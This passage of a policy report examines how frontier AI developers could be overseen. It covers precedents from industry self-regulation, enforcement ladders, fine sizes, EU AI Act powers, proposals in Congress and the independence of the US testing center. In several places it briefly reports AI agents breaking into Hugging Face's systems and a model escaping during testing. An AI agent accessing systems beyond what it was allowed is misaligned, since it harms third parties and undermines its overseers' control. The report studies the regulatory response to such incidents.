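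The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care disappointed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out that nearly every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a program at the same time, so there are no outsiders for comparison. The federal regulator also supervised the same plants, and nobody can say how they would have performed under the regulator alone. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of nuclear power and finance, name INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives among several reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, James Ellis (2015) asked both why the model works and why nobody can replicate it.

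### The NIH guidelines on genetic engineering

The case most like private AI research began in the 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The worst dangers of this recombinant DNA were speculative, as they are for much of AI, and scientists in the field were among the first to raise them. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to recommend precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

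At first the guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding. A committee of federal agencies then agreed to extend the requirement to research that other agencies funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Each institution had to have a biosafety committee and supervise its own scientists. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding, which gave universities that depended on federal grants a strong reason to comply.

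The government could not threaten to withdraw funding from companies that took none, however, so it offered them an incentive to follow the guidelines. In January 1977 the Commerce Department announced that it would process patent applications on recombinant DNA faster if the applicants certified that they followed the guidelines. A government explanation of the plan, *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, acknowledged that no existing law let the government require compliance from a private institution that did not accept its funding.

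The offer was clever because patents mattered greatly to young biotechnology companies, and the condition could also reach foreign inventors, who filed more than half of the high-technology applications at the US patent office. But it gave no incentive to companies that were in no hurry or kept their methods secret. Applicants also certified their own compliance, and could do so "either in whole or in part". The committee of federal agencies recommended legislation in March 1977, but Congress never passed a law extending the guidelines to private laboratories.

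The government never seems to have learned much about what private laboratories did. The guidelines published in the Federal Register (1994) still had separate sections on compliance and voluntary compliance. In a notice, NIH (1997) stated that private organizations at home and abroad had "elected to follow" the guidelines, but it gave no number and no evidence that anyone had checked. Genetic engineering has had no known catastrophe, which is reassuring about the technology but is little evidence that the guidelines worked, since the early fears may have been exaggerated.

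AI developers now face similar offers, such as government contracts and early warnings about software flaws. AI differs from recombinant DNA in where the leading research happens. Universities with federal grants did much of the pioneering work on recombinant DNA, so the binding rules attached to those grants covered many of the best laboratories, and companies hired scientists who had trained under them. Frontier AI models come from companies that pay for their own research. If the government attached safety conditions to its AI research grants today, they would mostly bind people who cannot afford to train a frontier model.

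### Boeing and delegated certification

Aircraft makers have to meet binding safety rules, but they do part of the checking themselves. Under a program that Congress requires, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some certification work to manufacturers, whose employees carry it out as the agency's authorized representatives. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do all the work itself.

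Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both planes had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. After an 18-month investigation, the House of Representatives' Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Democratic staff wrote the report (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*).

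The committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Under the delegation system, some Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf and should have alerted it to problems. But Business Jet Traveler reports several cases in which they failed to pass on information that could have made the plane safer. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

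Boeing had no legal duty to share some of the information it withheld, which the committee took as an argument for a disclosure requirement. The plane had also met the FAA's rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, according to Good Morning America.

One disaster isn't enough to show whether delegation is worse than the alternative. Manufacturers had certified many other aircraft this way, and an FAA engineer might have missed the same flaw. The FAA could refuse to let the plane fly, which is more power than any American agency ordinarily has over a new AI model. But that power was of little use while only Boeing knew the worrying facts. The accord has a similar weakness because its auditors report to the company's board, not the government.

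### What the successes share, and what AI has

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later work from the Tuck School of Business by Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, describes what effective programs had in common. They faced outside pressure, from campaigners or a government that might regulate, and had clear and impartial checks, often by third parties. They also had a forum where members could revise the rules. INPO had outside pressure and regular checks, while early Responsible Care had neither impartial checks nor a credible penalty.

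In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested how the law affected whether companies kept their promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because some companies promise under threat only to keep inspectors away.

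This finding qualifies the economic theory that a company keeps its promises for fear of a future law. The prospect of a law may persuade companies to make promises, but close, regular inspection seems to matter more for what they do afterward. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

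Penalties and rewards also have limits. *Resources* compared voluntary programs in the United States, Europe and Japan and found effects between zero and 28 percent, with energy programs typically achieving about 5 percent. Denmark refunded nearly all of an energy tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an efficiency agreement, and made them repay the full rebate if they broke it, but the savings were only about 2 to 8 percent. Strong incentives mainly increased how many companies joined, and did much less to increase what each achieved.

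AI developers partly meet the nuclear industry's first condition, a shared fate. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people asked questions about every frontier developer. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to warn one another of dangers, and there are few enough developers for their chief executives to meet in one room. But they compete for the same customers, which American utilities mostly did not. A developer that helps a careless rival become safer may also help it launch sooner, and some of the customers who leave a rival after an accident will go to a developer that has avoided one.

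The government's power over AI developers is less useful to the accord than the nuclear regulator's power was to INPO. Such power supports a voluntary commitment only if companies expect officials to use it when someone breaks the commitment. INPO's members knew what could lead the regulator to intervene, but the accord's signatories have no comparable warning. Officials forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but nobody accused Anthropic of breaking a voluntary commitment.

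No American agency regularly visits frontier developers to inspect their work, either. Judging by Short and Toffel's evidence, more routine inspection would probably improve compliance more than stronger threats would. It would matter most for developers with weak records. xAI, for instance, missed its own deadline for a final safety framework by about three months, so signing a new commitment is poor evidence that such a company will meet its deadlines.

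AI falls furthest behind the chemical industry in measurement. Before Responsible Care began, a law already required every factory to report its emissions in the same way, whether or not it later joined the program. Economists needed those reports to tell that the program had not cut pollution. Nothing comparable exists for AI. If the six signatories report fewer incidents in 2027, outsiders won't know whether they became safer, changed what they count, or were improving anyway. A developer that already had an internal safety team when it signed can keep its promise to have one by pointing to that team, much as companies in 33/50 took credit for cuts they had made before the program existed.

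A first step would be for developers to count incidents the same way. They could use the definition of a "control incident" that federal agencies published in October, but Microsoft, Amazon and other developers outside the accord would also need to report under it to provide a comparison group. A baseline would require figures from before the accord. Companies could reconstruct these from logs they still have from early 2026, but they have no general duty to keep those logs.

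## Penalties, and the power to stop a release

Nuclear operators listened to their industry's safety institute partly because a federal regulator could shut their plants. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explained why such a power matters even when officials rarely use it. They described an enforcement ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that a regulator takes when a company does not comply.

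### The enforcement ladder

Suppose a law requires AI developers to hire an independent auditor, and one of them misses the deadline. A regulator following Ayres and Braithwaite would respond roughly like this:

1. An official calls the company, asks what went wrong and offers help.
2. If the company still has no auditor, the agency sends a formal warning with a new date.
3. The agency fines the company.
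4. Prosecutors bring charges, if managers have lied or deliberately defied the law.
5. The agency suspends the company's permission to release models.
6. The agency withdraws that permission for good.

The company can end the process at any step by hiring the auditor, and the regulator then goes back to talking. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide bottom.

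Starting with persuasion has practical advantages. It is cheap enough for a small agency to use on many companies at once. Many breaches are honest mistakes, and a company fined for one may become resentful, hide its next problem and send lawyers to every meeting. That would make frontier AI harder to regulate, because regulators get most of their information from the companies.

But some companies comply only when it is in their interest. If a regulator can only talk, these companies can agree politely and change nothing, and more careful competitors will notice that they went unpunished. Persuasion works on these companies when they know that the regulator's next step will hurt them more than complying would.

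Intermediate penalties also matter. An agency that can only impose a total ban will rarely do so over a missed deadline, since a ban would also hurt customers and employees who did nothing wrong. Companies know this, so they don't believe the threat. They can believe that an agency will impose a modest fine, and a harsher penalty looks reasonable once a company has ignored one.

The ladder is less suited to sudden, severe dangers. It depends on the regulator having time for a second conversation, and there may be no time if a newly released model can help someone build a weapon. In such cases, officials need the power to start near the top.

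Here is how the main arrangements for overseeing AI compare:

| Step | The accord, and British testing | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand information | Missing | Reports set by law; further demands mainly through an attorney general's investigation | Yes |
| Require a fix | Missing | Missing | Yes |
| Fine | Missing | Yes, but small | Yes |
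| Take a model off the market | Missing | Missing | Yes, by a request that a fine backs up |
| Ban a developer altogether | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The federal government used export law to take Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. Washington can therefore persuade companies and, in some cases, remove a model, but it has almost no powers in between. If a company quietly fails to hire its auditor under the accord, an export ban would be too severe, and officials have no smaller penalty to use.

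### How a promise can become enforceable

A company can get into legal trouble for breaking a voluntary promise, even if no AI law requires it to keep that promise. Older, more general laws can apply in four main ways.

Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a developer falsely advertises that an outside auditor has checked its safety controls, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act, provided the claim would matter to a reasonable customer. The commission has enforced privacy promises this way for years. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' data, and Facebook settled by accepting a binding order. In 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating that order. This route is slow because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it, as it did with Facebook. Andrew Ferguson,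 who heads the commission, also helps lead the White House AI task force, so he is well placed to warn the accord's signatories that he will apply this law to their public promises.

Promises to investors carry more immediate risk. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Under American securities law, people who buy shares can sue over a materially false statement in such a document without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

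This gives a company a reason to be accurate, but also to promise less. After reading the prospectus closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but won't slow its frontier research unilaterally. He also thought the document played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, which a lawyer worried about shareholder suits would probably have advised.

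Warnings protect a company too, since investors can't easily complain about a danger they read about before buying. Anthropic's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It includes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But American courts have let investors sue over warnings that presented something as a mere possibility when it had already happened. A successful suit compensates shareholders for a fall in the share price, but does nothing for someone the model injured.

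Contracts are the third route. The accord itself probably isn't a contract, because the government gave the companies nothing definite in return. But an agency that buys AI could copy the accord's promises into its purchasing contracts. A supplier that then falsely certified that it had an independent auditor could face a claim under the False Claims Act, which makes contractors repay up to three times what the government lost.

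The last route is a negligence suit, in which a court can compare the company's precautions with what others in the industry do. If five of the accord's six signatories have had real audits by 2027 and the sixth hasn't, people harmed by the sixth can cite the other five's audits. The claimant would still have to show that an audit would probably have prevented the injury, which may be hard.

A company can be liable for carelessness even if the rest of its industry is just as careless. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they would have avoided if they had carried working radios. Most tugs had none, but the court held the owners liable because a whole trade may fall short of reasonable care.

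### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

The most important test of general law so far is a lawsuit that doesn't depend on any promise. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court over the intrusion into Hugging Face. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) sets out LASST's argument that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system without permission or causes someone or something else to do so.

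A California law in force since January 2026 blocks what would be OpenAI's most obvious defense, that its models acted on their own. When AI has allegedly harmed someone, a defendant who developed, modified or used it can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Despite the new law, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The complaint therefore alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Even if that is true, a court might distinguish between knowing that agents were poorly controlled and knowing that they were breaking into Hugging Face. LASST may also have to justify bringing a case about another organization's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

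LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Such an order would matter more for oversight than any damages, because a judge could punish the company for a later breach, which no federal AI agency can currently do. But the judge would have to decide what counts as adequate control of an AI agent, with help from experts hired by the two sides. A specialist regulator would be better at that, but the United States doesn't have one with the necessary powers.

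### What the binding laws can do

California, New York and the EU have the strongest laws specifically on frontier models. Their penalties differ enormously:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
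| Who enforces | The state attorney general, in court | The state attorney general, in court | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Who can have a model withdrawn | Nobody, under this law | Nobody, under this law | The Commission |

Both states make large developers follow their own safety frameworks, but the fine for ignoring one is very small for a company of that size.

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's website, a company that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model risks the same maximum fine as one with an unsafe model, 3 percent of its turnover. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no such hearing before it had to withdraw Fable 5.

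The power to remove a model is weaker than it looks. *Article 93*, also on the European Commission's website, lets officials "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the act's direct penalty is again a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover. A company that earns much more than that from a model in Europe could find it cheaper to pay once than to withdraw the model, though it would risk further fines and a public fight. No company has tested this so far.

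### How large a fine would have to be

To deter a purely profit-minded company, the expected penalty (the fine times the chance of detection) has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. In an invented example, a developer with $24 billion in yearly revenue, or $2 billion a month, has a new model ready but must by law wait a month for a safety audit to finish. The model would raise sales by a quarter, so waiting costs $500 million. The example ignores reputation, lawsuits and the cost of running the model.

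With a 50 percent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $1 billion, because half of $1 billion is $500 million. With a 10 percent chance, it has to exceed $5 billion. The real maximum fines fall short in both cases:

| | 50% chance of detection | 10% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fine needed | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected cost of the EU maximum ($720 million) | $360 million | $72 million |
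| Expected cost of New York's maximum for a repeat violation ($3 million) | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Expected cost of California's maximum ($1 million) | $500,000 | $100,000 |

At these prices, a 50 percent chance of California's maximum fine costs a company as much, on average, as about 43 minutes of delay. A prosecutor could count several violations, but would need a thousand to reach the $1 billion in the first column. The EU's fine would be enough to deter a company only if the chance of detection were at least 69 percent.

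The result depends heavily on how much the month is worth. If the new model raised sales by only 5 percent, waiting would cost $100 million, and the EU's maximum fine would deter the company at a 50 percent chance of detection but not at 10 percent. If AI is the company's whole business, its size doesn't affect the EU result, because the fine and the gain both grow with revenue. A company with other large businesses has more to lose. Lawfare estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, exceeds €9 billion, based on revenue that mostly has little to do with selling AI models.

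Inspections and the power to take a model off the market would both help more than a slightly bigger fine. If inspections raised the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent, the necessary fine would fall by four-fifths. And a regulator that can withdraw a model doesn't have to guess what a head start is worth. If the company loses $500 million for each month its model is unavailable, then at a 50 percent chance of detection, a two-month withdrawal cancels the gain from launching a month early. At a 10 percent chance, the withdrawal would have to last ten months.

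### The EU's code of practice

The EU combines a voluntary code of practice with compulsory duties. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The Act doesn't specify in detail how to do this, so the code fills in the details, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Following the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the law. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove in some other way that it meets them.

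Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed at all. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

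The Commission can also make a particular promise binding, a power that has no equivalent in the White House accord. If a developer under scrutiny offers a way to reduce a systemic risk, officials can turn the offer into a legal decision and close the case. The company then avoids a finding that it broke the law, but it can't quietly drop the commitment.

For the first year the AI Office could only talk, and its officials still prefer to start that way, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They have since moved up the ladder about as Ayres and Braithwaite would advise:

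- On 31 July 2026, two days before its powers began, the Commission said it was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. The date comes from Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, whose firm represents developers in such matters. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, which dates them to 1 September.
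- In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a report by Euronews.
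- In early December Bloomberg reported that formal cases against both companies could open that month, though the decision might slip to January, as Faisal (2026) relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

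The AI Office has not yet fined anyone under these rules, and it may have trouble doing so when a model escapes during testing. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such escapes, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers its internal hacking evaluation. The argument is stronger for the unreleased model involved than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 20 companies were already using. If it succeeds, the act would not cover one of the most serious AI incidents so far, and the EU would need to close that gap.

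Fines can also come too late. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under a different digital law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so by the end of an equally slow AI case, the model at issue would have been replaced. A fine could still influence how the company treats its next model, but the faster powers, such as requiring a fix, matter more while a model is in use.

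### Why a president can't simply require the tests

An American president's executive orders mainly direct federal agencies. To bind a private company, for example by ordering a developer to hand over its models for testing, the president needs a power that comes from the Constitution or from a law Congress has passed. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, after President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over steel mills so that a strike wouldn't interrupt supplies for the Korean War. The court ruled that neither source gave Truman that power, even in wartime.

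No existing law clearly lets the government demand a commercial AI model for testing. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software security company Black Duck, called voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. This is one executive's reading and no court has ruled on it, but it fits Trump's June 2026 order, which avoids claiming a licensing power.

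Presidents can get around the limit by finding an old law that covers part of the problem. Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand test results, and Trump's officials used export law against Fable 5. Neither law fits well, because the Defense Production Act has no explicit provision on AI safety and export law covers foreigners' access to technology, regardless of the risk a model poses to Americans. A company that challenged either use in court might win, which could end the whole scheme. A law written for the purpose would be safer for everyone, including developers who want to know in advance what the government can demand.

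### The proposals in Congress

Senators made several proposals in September and October 2026, after the summer's incidents. The senators agree that developers should disclose more to the government, but disagree about who should set the standards and what should happen to a company that doesn't meet them.

Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

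Daily fines are a good idea, because the cost keeps rising until the company complies. But for the developer in the earlier example, one violation lasting a month would cost at most $7.5 million, while waiting would cost $500 million. To deter the developer, the board would have to find dozens of violations or have some power other than fines.

Other senators were discussing a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Congress wouldn't have to predict which tests will matter in three years, since what is reasonable can change with the technology. But companies and officials would argue about the word "reasonable" until regulators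 or courts defined it more clearly, and a power to ask for proof is useful only if poor proof has consequences.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework with the most detailed standards of these proposals. The standards agency NIST would set safety requirements, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework isn't yet a bill and that its penalties are undecided. An aide said they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation.

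An older bill, proposed in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is tougher on release. It would require developers of advanced AI to put their systems through an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. A company that deployed a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. At the minimum rate, a month's head start would cost only about $30 million, but the bill would also make the release itself illegal, so a court could order the company to stop.

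The political dispute over these bills is largely about state law. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said that a federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state rules, and he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety. Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate asking instead for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories' concern about states is well founded, because developers would face fewer consequences than they do now if Congress replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a federal duty that carried no penalty.

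Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Pressure from outside safety law

Even without a safety law, the government can hurt a developer. The clearest example came in early 2026, when the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The label can shut a company out of defense contracts and discourage other contractors from using its products. Congress created this kind of power mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

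The government had a real argument in the underlying dispute, since a military has reason not to want a private company deciding which lawful operations its software may support. The government could have taken its business elsewhere by ending the contract. By applying the label, it went further and treated a disagreement about terms as a security threat.

Critics call this arbitrary, and the government's behavior supports that view. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model on the government's terms, which makes little sense if the model is a danger to the supply chain. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while the case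 continued. In October Anthropic still included the dispute among the risks it described to investors.

The designation also shows why raw pressure is a poor replacement for the missing steps of the ladder. A fine for skipping an audit gives every developer a reason to get its audit done. But the designation punished a company for keeping limits on dangerous uses of its model, which encouraged other developers to have fewer limits, or at least to stop defending them in public. The same tools could support safety if agencies tied them to published conditions. Congress could, for example, require pre-release testing for AI sold to the government. Companies would then know how to keep their contracts, and a court could check whether officials had applied the condition fairly.

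## Who the watchdog answers to, and how it can fail

When the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, it used its power over a developer for something other than safety. A watchdog's power can be misused in the same way if politicians direct its work. A watchdog can also fail if it has a second job that conflicts with oversight, if outsiders can't check its decisions, or if it can't stand up to the companies it oversees.

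### Political control

CAISI, the US government's testing center, has never been legally independent. It belongs to NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department, and the president can fire the commerce secretary at any time. Its results had some protection from politics, mainly because the staff who produced them worked several layers of management below the White House.

Some of those layers disappeared in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cites two former officials who told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a bigger change, in which three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser,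 and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center.

CAISI has had little leadership of its own to resist this. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

The danger is that officials with political goals will decide which models the center tests, which results it publishes or how it words a warning. In August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the agency published weak employment figures, and accused her without evidence of rigging them. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a CAISI test result, but the center's staff know what happened to McEntarfer, and that could make them cautious even without an order.

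To explain the move, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. This explanation is plausible, since in June one set of officials took Fable 5 off the market while another negotiated the release of GPT-5.6. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but pointed to the SI Force and the report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned. Some observers also think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Still, CAISSI could share its results quickly with the White House without the White House supervising the people who write them.

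The SI Force puts political appointees in charge of the whole subject. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, former Uber executive Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Kupor heads the government's personnel agency and used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Stan reported that Clayton and Cairncross also run the task force's working group on the White House accord. All of them can get the president's attention, which CAISSI's staff probably couldn't do alone. But none of the four leaders has worked as an AI researcher, so they depend on others to interpret test results.

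The British and European watchdogs aren't independent either, but the EU AI Office at least enforces a published law and answers to a court.

Congress could make CAISSI harder to reshape. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorize its funding. If the bill became law, a president could no longer abolish the center by memo. To protect the center's findings too, the law would have to specify who has final authority over them.

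### Two jobs that conflict

Besides testing models and serving as industry's contact point, CAISI is supposed to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards, according to NIST. It also represents the country abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

If CAISI found that an American model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus and published the finding, European officials could cite it in support of the kind of rules that CAISI is supposed to argue against. CAISI's role as the industry's contact causes less trouble, because testers have to talk to the companies anyway. But someone whose job is to keep a company cooperating may find it awkward to give that company bad news.

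The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because a 1954 law required it both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. In the mid-1960s the commission's experts updated a 1957 study of a severe reactor accident. The worst-case estimate rose from about 3,400 deaths to about 45,000. The commission, which was trying to persuade utilities to build reactors, did not publish the new estimate until 1973, under pressure from critics using the Freedom of Information Act. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency.

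The Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their platforms. A strict inspector could slow the drilling that brought in the money. A government investigation in 2010 found that one inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company. That April the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. The Interior Department then divided the agency's work among three bodies, one each for leasing, revenue and safety.

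Separating the jobs doesn't guarantee good oversight. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 under the new nuclear regulator. The offshore inspectors had also been short of money and expertise, which a reorganization can't fix by itself.

CAISI would be easier to split than either of those agencies, because trade officials could take over the arguments with foreign governments. Those officials would lose some technical advice, and the center, which is very small, might lose a few staff, but its findings would be easier to believe.

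The National Security Agency has a more serious conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists points out that its director sets the standard for a covered frontier model under Trump's June order and decides which models meet it. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could use it for spying. Hackers obtained and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and others used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. There is no public evidence that the NSA has judged an AI model with its own needs in mind, but the process is classified, so outsiders probably couldn't tell if it had.

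### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework for pre-release reviews by 1 August 2026. Two days later, it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A few details, such as the exemption for open models, reached the press after officials met with leading technology companies (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

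The Trump administration's framework for evaluating AI models was still secret in early November. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued to obtain it on 1 September, arguing that officials were choosing which products companies could release and who could use them, without outside oversight (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it refused to release any of another 30 records, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

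The government did have to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies. Officials were therefore clearing customers more than a month before the framework existed. The government cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld, as the legal authority for the reviews.

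It mainly argues that publication could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says that the names of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. There is a good case for hiding those names, because the partners have early access to models that are unusually good at hacking, and thieves could use the names to find those models. The test questions also need protection, though Just Security notes that the June order lets officials share the assessments themselves with developers.

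These arguments apply much less to the basic procedure, because an attacker would learn little from details such as how long a review takes, what a developer has to hand over and whether it can appeal. The White House has already shown the framework to several companies. They may have promised to keep it confidential, but it is hard to believe that every sentence in it is dangerous to publish.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers the framework voluntary "in name only" since the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. If so, the framework's secrecy matters more, because some developers can't read the rules they have to follow. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would affect UK AISI's early tests.

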